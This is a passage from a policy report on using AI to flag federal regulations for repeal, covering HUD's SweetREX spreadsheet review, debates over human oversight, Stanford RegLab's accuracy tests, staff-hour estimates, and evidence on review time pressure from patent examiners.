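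An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Green argues that giving officials discretion helps little, because people tend to follow algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right. Under policies that call for meaningful review, reviewers are usually expected to be free to disagree, to understand the tool and to weigh all the relevant information. But Green cites research in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in which training reduced automation bias without removing it. It is also odd to ask staff to correct an algorithm that their agency adopted because it was supposed to outperform them.

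If people can't do this work, a rule requiring it gives false comfort. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing defendants, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness. Green argues that the court should have insisted on a better tool or none, because the judges' discretion could not make up for a bad one.

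The requirement also shifts blame to the people with the least control over the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the system's makers blamed the people using it, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent, and Green holds him and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use it. Officials can praise an algorithm's performance and point to the human check when asked about its errors. DOGE did much the same at HUD when it advertised large savings in hours and told staff that they controlled every decision. The spreadsheet would have shown an official's AGREE beside any section HUD repealed by mistake.

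Green adds that even perfect review would not settle whether an agency should use the tool at all. At HUD, staff who caught every wrong flag would still have been reviewing a list of possible deletions using criteria they had not chosen. Their good work might even have made the exercise harder to object to.

Much of Green's evidence comes from tools that make predictions about people or match faces. An official who doubts a legal flag can read the statute, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, so many legal flags should be easier to check than a risk score. Reading the statute helps less when the software claims that a section's costs outweigh its benefits. Green acknowledges that oversight sometimes works, though his case depends on those successes being exceptions. He mentions a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose users managed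 to override many of its errors, and says that people can do better if they record their own answer before seeing the algorithm's. He writes that how far such measures could improve oversight is "an open empirical question".

For that reason, Green wants agencies to produce their evidence before they start. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, considering whether the use is unacceptable in principle, how much human discretion the decision needs, and whether tests show the algorithm to be reliable. It would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests testing this through experiments with ordinary people, then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring it once it is in use. The public or an elected body would review the justification and could refuse approval. For federal agencies, he suggests a process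 like notice and comment.

If HUD had followed this advice, it might have given some reviewers a trial spreadsheet with known errors, counted how many errors they reversed, and published the result before using SweetREX on real rules. The trial would have been hard to fit into the 60 days that the February 2025 order allowed, but it would have produced a catch rate, which neither HUD nor the two states have published.

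### Public Citizen's case against any use

The consumer group Public Citizen goes further and opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, including the search for old rules to revise. It argues in *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) that language models invent information and have a weak grasp of law, and that their apparent accuracy can lead staff to trust false statements. Rulemaking also requires value judgements, such as how much clean air is worth, which the group thinks a model cannot make.

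Skerry rejects the argument that agencies need help finding rules to work on. In her view, their biggest obstacle is corporate and political opposition to finishing rules. That may well be true of new protections, but such opposition seems less likely to explain why the health department's rules kept a reference to a revoked cottage cheese standard for 24 years.

Most importantly, Skerry expects checking to take longer than having experts do the work themselves, because staff would have to verify every item the model relied on and look for anything it left out. She was writing about the record for a new rule, meaning the evidence and analysis behind it. Her claim is plausible there because an omission could be almost anywhere, but it is hardly true of a broken citation. Many flags fall between these cases, and she gives no timings, so the claim still needs testing for them.

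Public Citizen also proposes safeguards in case agencies, which already use AI, continue to do so. It wants them to disclose each use, test systems before deployment, monitor them continuously, consult staff and their unions, and publish comparisons with human alternatives. It also insists on human verification. If Skerry is right about how long that takes, an agency that complied would save no time by using AI. Public Citizen may accept that, since it would prefer agencies not to use AI. Green has less faith in human verification, but he would let software make some decisions largely by itself if they needed little discretion and the software had passed rigorous tests.

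### Checking fewer recommendations more closely

Officials may not need to review some decisions individually. Green warns that where a task needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, too much human involvement could make the results worse. Correcting broken citations comes close to such a task. Staff could supervise the process and check only some of the results.

Staff shortages lead some officials to a similar conclusion. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. They would run without a person only where the agency had a strong system for managing risk (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable'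 due to cuts*). At the same conference, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said he favoured keeping humans in the loop.

Rojas was talking about AI tasks in general, especially in computer security, and did not propose repealing rules without staff review. Limits on what a program can do on a network don't apply neatly to rulemaking. An agency could let software flag sections but not draft or submit a repeal, and somebody would still have to decide which flags to act on. His remark is better evidence of how few people may be available to make those decisions.

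The best argument for selective checking is that an agency has a fixed number of staff hours. Suppose it has 500 hours to review 1,000 flags. An equal split gives each flag half an hour, which may be too long for a broken citation and much too short for a tenant protection. If the agency can identify the 100 most consequential flags, it can spend four hours on each and still have 100 hours to check a sample of the rest.

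Some rules can have far greater consequences than others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of Regulation E, which covers electronic payments. One section, on how quickly banks must investigate disputed charges, contains 1.5 per cent of the regulation's words but accounted for 47 per cent of the violations that bank examiners cited. Cato used the figures to argue that deleting half the text of federal rules would not halve their cost, though it thought that AI, "done well", could find some unnecessary rules. The figures also give an official with limited time a reason to start with the section on disputed charges.

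Two Virginia agencies have tried this kind of sorting with permits, running pilots in which AI checked applications for missing information. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management thinks such scans could direct staff to the applications that need a closer look. Under the House bill, the budget office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would also review the software itself at least once a year. Such a review might reveal that the system misreads a whole class of statutes, which reviewers who each see a few dozen flags could easily miss. But a yearly review would come too late for rules that agencies had already repealed.

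All this assumes that someone can tell which flags matter before examining them closely. The hypothetical HUD section on inspection notices looked minor, but a later statute required it. If the same software ranks the flags, a model that missed the statute might also mark the section as low risk. The agency would also have to accept that some wrong deletions will go through unread. That may be tolerable for cross-references but is much harder to defend for rules that people's homes or safety depend on.

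### Where the facts could settle the argument

Much of this disagreement depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose staff catch 60 per cent of wrong flags. If 5 flags in 1,000 are wrong, 2 mistaken deletions go forward, and the states' confidence looks reasonable. If 200 are wrong, 80 go forward with the same quality of review. It also matters whether a reviewer can see the error in the spreadsheet or has to know about a statute missing from the software's output.

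The three views also differ on how long review takes. The case made by Husted and the sponsors of the House bill depends on most flags taking minutes to check, while Skerry expects verification to take longer than doing the work from scratch. Both could be right about different kinds of flag, in which case an agency would need to know how many of each it has. Green doubts that reviewers would notice the errors even with enough time. To answer him, an agency would have to show that its own staff reverse wrong flags under ordinary working conditions.

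The case for selective checking needs different evidence, about where harmful errors occur. If they cluster in sections that officials can recognise in advance, such as safety rules or those with a complicated statutory history, staff can concentrate on them. If the errors are scattered among sections that look trivial, checking a sample can show roughly how many there are but will miss most of them. An agency would then have to read the rest, improve the software or drop the batch, unless the law allowed it to repeal sections that no official had examined.

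## How often automated flags are wrong and what it takes to notice

Neither DOGE nor HUD appears to have published an error rate for SweetREX, and the HUD employee who complained that it misread the law didn't say how many flags staff had examined. HUD asks for more evidence about some other software. In its *AI Technical Requirements*, it asks suppliers of features such as fraud detection for an error analysis showing how many real cases the software finds and how many false alarms it raises.

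The closest measurements come from Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which has tested software that searches statutes for particular kinds of provisions, such as those that create crimes. Finding every such provision is easier than deciding whether to repeal a regulation, so SweetREX may well be less accurate than the software RegLab tested.

### A Stanford system for searching statutes

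The two main figures RegLab reports are precision, the share of the software's picks that belong on the list, and recall, the share of the items belonging on the list that the software picks. If a tool flags 1,000 sections for deletion and 950 of the flags are sound, its precision is 95 per cent and staff have 50 wrong flags to catch. If it also missed 950 sections it should have flagged, its recall is only 50 per cent.

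*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes RegLab's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). STARA splits a legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words and attaches the headings above each piece, the definitions of its terms and any opening words that govern it, because a subparagraph is often a sentence fragment that makes no sense without them. A language model turns the user's description of what to look for into detailed criteria. A keyword filter then cuts the code to a few thousand candidates, and a model (Meta's Llama 3.3 in these tests) assesses each one and generates an explanation.

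The researchers tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists.

| What STARA looked for | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of the U.S. Code that create federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Sections of the U.S. Code that require reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| San Francisco commissions and similar bodies | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

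Surani and colleagues measured recall by comparing STARA's results with the existing lists. They read every listed item that STARA seemed to have missed, to check whether it had expired or never belonged there. They measured precision by drawing 50 results at random for each subject and judging them by hand. These samples are small, so the three mistakes in 50 for San Francisco could come from a true error rate anywhere between about 1 and 17 per cent. They acknowledge that the recall figures may also be too high, because the list of crimes came from a search for stock phrases and STARA uses keywords too, so both could have missed the same oddly worded provisions.

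Without the attached context, when the model had only the bare text and basic instructions, its precision on federal crimes was much lower, at 58 per cent, probably because civil penalties and disciplinary measures look much like crimes. The model also had to extract the forbidden conduct, the seriousness of the offence and the penalty. Even the full system got all three right for only 76 per cent of the provisions in a sample. A deletion flag also comes with an explanation, so an agency might likewise find its flags more reliable than the explanations.

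Other ways of searching did much worse. A commercial tool, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, found about 7 per cent of the known federal crimes and cited 121 provisions that don't exist. Two San Francisco employees spent about two hours looking for 35 known commissions in the city's Administrative Code, and one found 60 per cent of them and the other found 86 per cent. This supports the claim by Husted and others that software can find what staff overlook.

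### San Francisco's reporting duties

San Francisco's lawyers then used STARA to find every report that city law required departments to write. The search covered nearly 16 million words and found 528 requirements, according to the City Attorney's Office in *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). After setting aside 40 that the city could not change by ordinary legislation or was already dealing with, the lawyers had 488 left. They asked departments which reports the departments had stopped producing, could merge with others or no longer found useful. The lawyers proposed modifying 34 requirements and deleting 140, including one for a report every two years on newspaper racks that the city had removed.

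The lawyers checked every result by hand, according to a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants. The scan took minutes, but everything afterwards took about as long as it would have without AI, according to the same case study, which its author wrote with AI assistance. The published accounts do not give the number of results the lawyers rejected, so San Francisco's experience does not supply an error rate either. The division of work was sensible, since the software only had to find the reports and officials decided which ones to drop.

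The next people to check the work had a harder time. As introduced, San Francisco's *Various Codes* ordinance amended 11 codes. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) put the proposal at 351 pages, and it had grown to 362 by the time the city's Board of Supervisors considered it in June 2026. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, had two days to review and summarise it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. She complained that the official summary left out some changes and that she and a colleague had trouble identifying others, Mission Local (2026) reported. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, ran the ordinance through the chatbot Claude to understand it.

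The board put off its vote for two weeks and restored several requirements, including reports on sexual harassment and on the number of small businesses that city case managers had helped. It then approved the ordinance seven to four and adopted it on 21 July. The lawyers had examined the items one at a time, but gave the supervisors a single document too long for some of them to follow.

### Yes-or-no questions about state law

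A test published in March 2026 used questions closer to those in HUD's spreadsheet. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked STARA and two commercial tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments. The questions came from a benchmark that Hariri and Ho (2025) introduced in *AI for Statutory Simplification*. Its answers are based on comparison tables that lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

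STARA's answers matched the tables 83 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for Lexis+ AI and 58 per cent for Westlaw AI. Answering yes to everything would have scored 50 per cent. The researchers then checked the 181 questions where STARA had answered yes and the government's lawyers had answered no, and found that STARA was right on 135. Counting those as correct raised its accuracy to 92 per cent. RegLab built STARA and made this full correction only for its own system, so the published gap is somewhat too wide. But when the researchers also checked Westlaw's disputed answers on three questions, only 5 of 47 were right.

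These corrections complicate measuring a catch rate. When a HUD official disagrees with the software, the official may be the one who missed a statute. Someone has to settle these disagreements before an agency can count them as wrong flags.

Most of STARA's remaining false positives came from misreading provisions. Many involved expired law still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years before October 2000. STARA also treated a Michigan provision on sharing information with the federal food stamp programme as permission to deduct food stamp debts. A reviewer could catch either mistake by reading the provision carefully.

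STARA also missed 69 provisions, which were harder to check because it gave no source for them. In some cases the keyword filter removed an unusually worded provision before it reached the model. In others the state's rule was in a regulation, and STARA searched only statutes.

Misses of this sort matter more in a search for rules to delete, because overlooking a statute that requires a section produces a wrong deletion flag. Suppose an agency has 1,000 sections, of which statutes require 200, and its software misses the requirement 11 per cent of the time, about the rate at which STARA missed provisions in this test. If the software makes no other mistakes, it will mark 822 sections "not required" and be wrong about 22 of them, or just under 3 per cent. At an agency where statutes require 600 of the 1,000 sections, the same software will mark 466 "not required" and be wrong about 66, or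 14 per cent. The share of wrong flags at one agency may therefore be a poor guide to the share at another, even if both use the same software.

How a question is asked also affects accuracy. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 per cent.

When RegLab researchers tested commercial legal research tools for *Hallucination-Free?* in 2024, the main worry was that the tools made things up. Westlaw's 121 imaginary provisions show that this was still a problem in 2025. In the 2026 test, however, the commercial tools often cited real provisions that contained the right keywords but dealt with something else. These errors are harder to notice than imaginary provisions because a reviewer who looks up the citation will find it.

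Today's best models would probably misread fewer provisions than Llama 3.3, but they still can't take account of a statute that the program never gave them. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the Code of Federal Regulations among the codes that STARA can now search, but these tests covered only statutes and a city's laws.

### What exposes a wrong flag

The time it takes to catch a wrong flag depends largely on where the evidence against it is. A misquoted statute is about the easiest case. Suppose a flag misquotes a statute as saying that HUD "may" inspect boarding houses, and on that basis recommends deleting HUD's section on those inspections. (The HUD sections and statutes here are invented unless the text names a source.) The reviewer opens the statute, finds that the word is "shall", and rejects the flag within five minutes. She could reject a flag that cites a nonexistent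 provision just as quickly.

Now suppose the statute really does say that HUD "may" charge landlords for inspections, and a section of the rules sets the fee at $80. If the software flags the section as having no legal basis, it is wrong, because the statute permits the fee without requiring it. A lawyer should spot this once she reads the statute. If the software flags only that no statute requires the fee, the statute on her screen seems to support that. But the law that funds the inspections requires HUD to recover their full cost from landlords, so HUD has to charge something. Finding that requirement could take an afternoon, and she would need some reason to start looking.

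A section may also matter because another part of the rules depends on it. HUD's section 100.500 covers housing practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. When HUD proposed removing it, the department also proposed removing a sentence in section 100.5(b) that refers readers to it, according to Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*. There is no sign that SweetREX was involved. But if software had flagged section 100.500 because no other rule mentioned it, a reviewer who read only that section would have had no reason to object. A search for the section number would expose the mistake in minutes, but it would miss a form at another agency that uses the section's definition without citing it. Tracing that sort of dependence might take hours of phone calls.

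Court cases are harder still, because their effects often appear in neither the rule nor the statute. According to Mondaq, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can sue under the Fair Housing Act over discriminatory effects, and litigation later stopped HUD's 2020 revision of the rule before it took effect. HUD's housing lawyers would know about such prominent events, but reviewers are more likely to miss an obscure settlement. Suppose HUD once ended a lawsuit by promising, with a court's approval, to keep a notice requirement for ten years. Flagging the requirement as optional would be wrong until the ten years are up. The lawyer who handled the case could explain this in one phone call, but if she has retired, a reviewer could spend a day reading the statutes and still agree with the flag.

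Reviewers can find some mistakes only by asking the people who rely on a rule. San Francisco's ordinance would have removed or cut back requirements that supplied information to the city's Department on the Status of Women, including a duty on the police and the district attorney to share domestic violence data. Mission Local reported that supervisors restored these requirements in the final two weeks. By then the process had lasted more than a year, and city lawyers had consulted departments about what to keep. If a flag had described the reports as unused, a lawyer could not have disproved it from the city code. A HUD official with a hundred rows to finish by the end of the day has little chance of finding out which tenants or lenders depend on a section.

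The Stanford tests would miss most of these harder cases. The researchers took their answers from legal texts and lists based on them, so a system could score 100 per cent without any information about a settlement or about who uses a report. Accuracy of 92 per cent on such questions is impressive, but an agency should not infer from it that 92 per cent of its deletion flags are safe to follow.

### When the flag is right and repeal is still a mistake

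Even if no statute requires a section, the agency still has to decide whether to repeal it. The Cato Institute describes DOGE's plan as a search for rules that are neither required by statute nor needed for a department's own operations. A rule on how much weight a ladder must hold could fit that description, yet people who climb ladders would be worse off without it.

Knowing that San Francisco could legally drop a report did little to help officials decide whether to drop it. The city was legally free to change 488 reporting requirements, but its lawyers and departments left 314 of them alone. Some of these reports tracked spending or borrowed money, and others still served a policy purpose or were fairly new.

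To answer that second question, an official repealing the ladder rule would want to know how many people were hurt before the rule existed, what compliance costs manufacturers, and whether a warning label would work as well. Jones and Ünel argue in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that a final rule needs evidence, consideration of alternatives and a coherent explanation, whether or not AI helped write it. They think an agency is probably safer in court if officials choose among several options from the software than if they simply adopt its only proposal. SweetREX gave HUD's reviewers one recommendation per section.

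A bad repeal of this kind would not even show up in the catch rate, because the flag's stated ground is true.

### Problems that never reach the list

Staff can estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, by checking a sample of flags. To estimate recall, the share of relevant rules that the software flagged, they also have to check rules it didn't flag. Similarly, a clerk could have verified all 1,449 sections on the official list of reports to Congress without learning that thousands of other sections also required reports.

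Reviewers can also miss outdated rules by asking too narrow a question. Surani and colleagues point out that San Francisco's code still requires anyone under 21 to have a parent's written consent to get a library card. The lawyers who reviewed the 528 reporting requirements would not have found this rule, however careful they were, because it has nothing to do with reports.

HUD's spreadsheet included the sections that SweetREX recommended keeping, but it gave a reason for keeping each one and didn't mark those where the software had missed a problem.

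## How many staff hours a full check would take

Some wrong flags take five minutes to reject and others take an afternoon. A short formula turns times like these into an estimate of the staff an agency would need to check a whole list:

hours = flags × (minutes to check + share disputed × minutes to write up a dispute) ÷ 60

staff-years = hours ÷ 1,500

The minutes to check apply to every flag, because a reviewer doesn't know which flags are sound until she has checked them. Suppose HUD has 1,000 flags and each takes an hour to check. Staff dispute one in ten and spend half an hour writing up each dispute. The write-ups add only three minutes to the average, which comes to 63 minutes per flag, and the review takes 1,050 hours, or 0.7 staff-years. But if a check takes 10 minutes and staff dispute 30 per cent of the flags, the write-ups raise the average from 10 minutes to 19. An agency whose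 software is often wrong will therefore need more staff time to review the same number of flags.

A staff-year is the time one full-time employee can give to review in a year, assumed here to be 1,500 hours. A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 paid hours a year, and leave, public holidays, training and meetings might take up 580 of them. Few officials could spend all the remaining time on flags. A lawyer who could spare one day a week would have about 300 hours, so five such lawyers would supply one staff-year.

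DOGE's plan to eliminate half of about 200,000 rules (it seems to have meant sections) would produce about 100,000 deletion flags. The table shows how many staff hours it would take to check them at four speeds, not counting time to write up disputes.

| Time per flag | Total hours | Staff-years at 1,500 hours | At 1,200 hours | At 1,800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
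| 1 hour | 100,000 | 67 | 83 | 56 |
| 2.4 hours | 240,000 | 160 | 200 | 133 |
| 36 hours | 3,600,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The estimate varies more than two hundredfold depending on the time allowed for checking each flag, but by a quarter at most depending on the length of the staff-year. The two longest checking times come from DOGE's own presentation.

### What DOGE's hours measured

One of the slides in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* is headed "Average Hours Required Per Regulatory Section". The text of the released scan gives these hours for lawyers:

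| Step | Lawyers without AI | Lawyers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research what statutes require and select what to keep | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and respond to 100,000+ comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

These totals don't match DOGE's claims on the same slide that the software saved 93 per cent of the time and increased output 15 times. Going from 30 hours to 1.2 would save 96 per cent and increase output 25 times. The totals FedScoop reported, 36 hours falling to 2.4, fit both claims. FedScoop described them as hours for legal and policy teams together, so the extra 6 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it are presumably for policy staff.

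FedScoop read the 36 hours as the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments on a proposed rule. The former Labor Department employee it interviewed called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect", since the work often took weeks even on rules the department was rushing out. Reviewing 100,000 comments in 36 staff hours would allow 1.3 seconds for each. The *Policy Backgrounder* from the Conference Board, a business research group, also treated the 93 per cent as a saving on comment review.

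The slide's heading suggests another reading, that 36 hours is the average time needed to take one section through the whole process. The Western Journal, a conservative news site, reported from an earlier DOGE presentation that the work would take people about 3.6 million hours without AI. That works out to 36 hours for each of the 100,000 sections DOGE expected to eliminate. On this reading, only one column of the slide covers comments. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reported that the software could process more than 100,000 comments in under half an hour, which is much closer to the 0.2 hours in that column than to 2.4.

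The comment column is still odd, because agencies receive comments on a proposed rule rather than on each section. DOGE may have spread the work across all the sections in a rule. If a rule repealed 100 sections, 10 hours per section would give lawyers 1,000 hours for the comments. With 100,000 comments, that would be 36 seconds each, which is more plausible than 1.3 seconds but still fast. Alternatively, DOGE may have mixed up its units. The Daily Beast noted that the basis for the 93 per cent was unclear, and three identical entries of 10 hours look more like guesses than measured times.

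Most of these hours have little to do with deciding whether a flag is right. Lawyers get no time to research what statutes require, with or without the software. With it, they get 1.2 hours per flag for drafts and comments. If policy staff spent all of their 1.2 hours per flag judging whether it was right, 100,000 flags would take 80 staff-years. But DOGE also expected them to comment on drafts and help review public comments, so they would have less time than that for judging flags. That time would also go to policy staff rather than lawyers, although the main question in the spreadsheet was a legal one.

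The 160 staff-years in the table are DOGE's estimate of the human work in the whole process, assuming that software would do the legal research. They include no time for lawyers to check that research by repeating it. The 2,400 staff-years are DOGE's estimate for the process without the software, and a full check of the flags would surely take far less.

### HUD's two weeks

HUD's staff completed what DOGE called "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* quotes a Washington Post report that three HUD employees confirmed the use of an AI tool on hundreds of lines of regulations, and perhaps more than 1,000. Ten eight-hour days would give one reviewer 4.4 minutes per section, ten reviewers 44 minutes, and fourteen about an hour. The number of people who did the work is unknown, so the speed alone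 doesn't prove that HUD's staff approved the results without checking them.

Even ten reviewers might not have had 44 minutes per section. Anyone who spent half of each day on other duties would have had about 22. The spreadsheet also had columns for both policy and legal approval. If five reviewers were policy staff and five were lawyers, and each group looked at every section, each group would have had about 22 minutes per section.

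Reviewers could have had more time for other reasons. The 1,083 sections probably included some that the software recommended keeping. If those made up half the list and reviewers spent little time on them, the time available for each section flagged for deletion would almost double. Some of the "decisions" may also have been provisional, since HUD told the Post that its process was "far from final", according to The Conference Board. An agency could settle these questions by publishing the number of reviewers and the hours they recorded.

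### Building an estimate for one section

Reading the regulations is a smaller job than their reputation suggests. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) found that the Code of Federal Regulations lost 611,419 words, or 0.57 per cent of its text, in the first year of Trump's second term. That implies a total of about 107 million words, or some 540 for each of DOGE's 200,000 regulations. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025* (Crews, 2025) put the code at 188,346 pages at the end of 2024, an average of a little under one page per regulation. That is about the length one would expect if DOGE was counting sections.

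An official reading carefully, at 200 words a minute, could read the average section in about three minutes. Reading the entire federal code once would take about six staff-years, so a small office could do it in a year, though Husted was right that no single person could digest a regulatory code of that kind. Most of the work in a proper check comes after the first reading.

The next table gives rough estimates of that work for two kinds of flag. The AI reports either that a section cites a repealed statute or that no statute requires the section. The estimates are averages, so some flags will take much longer to check.

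| Step | Minutes for a repealed citation | Minutes for "not required" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the section and the software's reason | 3 | 5 |
| Read the cited statute and look for others | 4 | 60 |
| Trace cross-references in other rules | 2 | 20 |
| Consult the office that runs the programme | 0 | 25 |
| Record the reasons | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 120 |

For the repealed citation, the reviewer looks up one provision and confirms that it was repealed and that no replacement has the same number. She doesn't need to ask the programme office whether the section is useful, because she is only correcting a reference. If the software recommended deleting the whole section because of that reference, she would have to do much more of the work in the last column.

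For the second flag, she might spend 15 minutes on the statute on her screen. She spends the rest of the hour searching later amendments, appropriations and neighbouring statutes for another law that requires the section. She will usually find nothing. If the flag is right, no such law exists, and she has to decide for herself when she has searched enough. A wrong flag may take less time, because she can stop once she finds the statute that requires the section.

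Tracing cross-references begins with a search for the section's number, which takes a minute or two. The reviewer then reads each rule that mentions it to see whether the rule would still work after the deletion. DOGE advertised that SweetREX's output would include "cross-cut regulation implications", which could shorten this step if they were reliable. In August 2025, AI specialists at the Cato Institute thought existing tools often struggled with overlapping and interdependent regulations. Newer models may do better, but an agency should test that on its own rules before dropping the 20 minutes allotted to this step.

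The 25 minutes for consulting the programme office include both the reviewer's time and that of the person consulted. An inspector may need only five minutes to explain why a notice period exists, but first the reviewer has to find the right inspector and explain the question. Recording the reasons takes another 10 minutes in this estimate, whichever way the reviewer decides. Skipping that step for every flag, as HUD's spreadsheet did for simple agreements, would save about 11 staff-years on 100,000 flags.

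The two-hour estimate could easily be too high for an agency with simple statutes and good records, and it is too low for a section that depends on an old court settlement. An agency could replace the estimate with a measured figure by timing a few experienced officials as they check 50 flags properly.

### If most of the flags are easy

Supporters of the software could reply that most flags won't need two hours. Regulations contain plenty of obsolete text that officials can remove without much research. The savings that the administration claimed for fiscal year 2025 included some examples. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* reports that the Treasury's 118 deregulatory actions were mainly tax notices and declarations that old rulings were obsolete. One set of guidance concerned a provision on "collapsible corporations" that Congress had permanently repealed in 2013,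 which an official could confirm in a few minutes. However, none of the 118 actions was a rulemaking, so they don't show how common such cases are among regulations.

Easy flags do reduce the total a great deal. Suppose an easy flag takes 10 minutes and a hard one takes two hours, as in the estimate above. For 100,000 flags, the work would divide as follows:

| Share of flags that are hard | Hours on easy flags | Hours on hard flags | Staff-years in all |
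|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,833 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 20% | 13,333 | 40,000 | 36 |
| 50% | 8,333 | 100,000 | 72 |

If only a fifth of the flags are hard, they still take three-quarters of the reviewers' time. The total depends heavily on how long each hard flag takes. At six hours each, the whole review would take 89 staff-years.

Nobody has published what share of SweetREX's recommendations were quick or slow to check. Its central question was whether a statute required a section, and the estimate puts checking that kind of claim at two hours. Some sections would have been so clearly obsolete that an official could agree at once, for example because the programme they governed had closed. For others, the official would have had to search the statutes.

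Someone also has to sort the flags, and some hard ones look easy, as the invented notice rule for HUD inspections did. If officials spend 10 minutes on every flag, the review takes 11 staff-years regardless of the mix of easy and hard flags, but they will answer some flags that they should have checked for longer. An agency could save more time by checking only a sample of the easy flags, provided it has sorted them correctly.

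### The people available to do it

HUD has lost many of the people who could do this work. The Real Deal's *Internal HUD memo warns of fraud, waste after DOGE cuts* (2025) reported in June that the department's Office of General Counsel had lost 39 per cent of its staff overall and 43 per cent of its field office staff. GlobeSt (2025), a property news site, relayed an internal forecast that half of the managing attorneys in the Chicago, San Francisco and Seattle offices, and all of those in Denver, would have left by the end of September. According to Bloomberg Law, the internal report warned that these losses were "significantly increasing litigation risk".

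HUD described the departures as largely voluntary and the restructuring as routine. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the department would have a plan to keep essential work going. Such a plan might well leave out a line-by-line review of old regulations.

HUD lost other staff as well as lawyers. *DOGE* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the cuts, put HUD's staff at 8,300 in February 2025 and counted more than 3,000 departures by January 2026. HUD sent layoff notices to about 442 employees in October 2025, according to National Mortgage Professional's *HUD Slashes Staff Amid Government Shutdown* (2025). NOTUS later reported that a court case had put the layoffs in the fair housing office on hold. Four HUD civil rights lawyers said in a letter that the office had already lost nearly 70 per cent of its attorneys since January 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's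 *HUD Issues Layoff Notices, Targeting Fair Housing Staff*.

The Transportation Department lost a smaller share of its workforce. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that it had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, or about 7 per cent, since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 attorneys. If 100 attorneys had each spent a tenth of their time reviewing rules, the department would have lost 10 staff-years of review, enough for 7,500 flags at two hours each.

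These departures reduce the hours available. They can also make each check take longer, because the colleagues who remembered an overlooked statute or settlement may have gone. The 25-minute allowance for consulting the programme office depends on somebody there still knowing why the section exists.

Even so, HUD could probably find the staff to check 1,083 sections carefully. If every section needed the full two hours, the job would take 2,166 hours, or about 1.4 staff-years. Five people working on nothing else could finish in three to four months. To finish in two weeks, HUD would need 27 people.

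DOGE's schedule created the same difficulty across the government. It gave agencies about four weeks to produce lists of regulations to repeal and until 1 September 2025 to settle the final lists, according to The Conference Board. If a fifth of 100,000 flags were hard, a full check would take 36 staff-years, a tiny part of the federal workforce's time. Completing it in four 40-hour weeks would take 333 people working on nothing else. They would need to know the programmes and the law, and many would have lawsuits, grants and inspections to deal with that month.

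## What shorter review times have done to official decisions

An agency that can't spare 333 people for a month will probably give each flag less time. Officials at other federal agencies have had to decide cases faster without software recommendations, so their records help show the effect of time pressure alone. The best evidence comes from patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application with each promotion.

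### Patent examiners

Examiners at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office spend an average of 19 hours on each patent application. They search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for anything that already discloses the invention or makes it obvious, then grant the patent or write a rejection. The Patent Office sets the time allowed per application by the examiner's technical field and federal pay grade, and cuts it by roughly 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion.

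Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. The table gives the hours for a simple field and a complex one. The last column shows how much more often examiners in all fields granted patents at each grade than they had at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours for compound tools | Hours for artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) |
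|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

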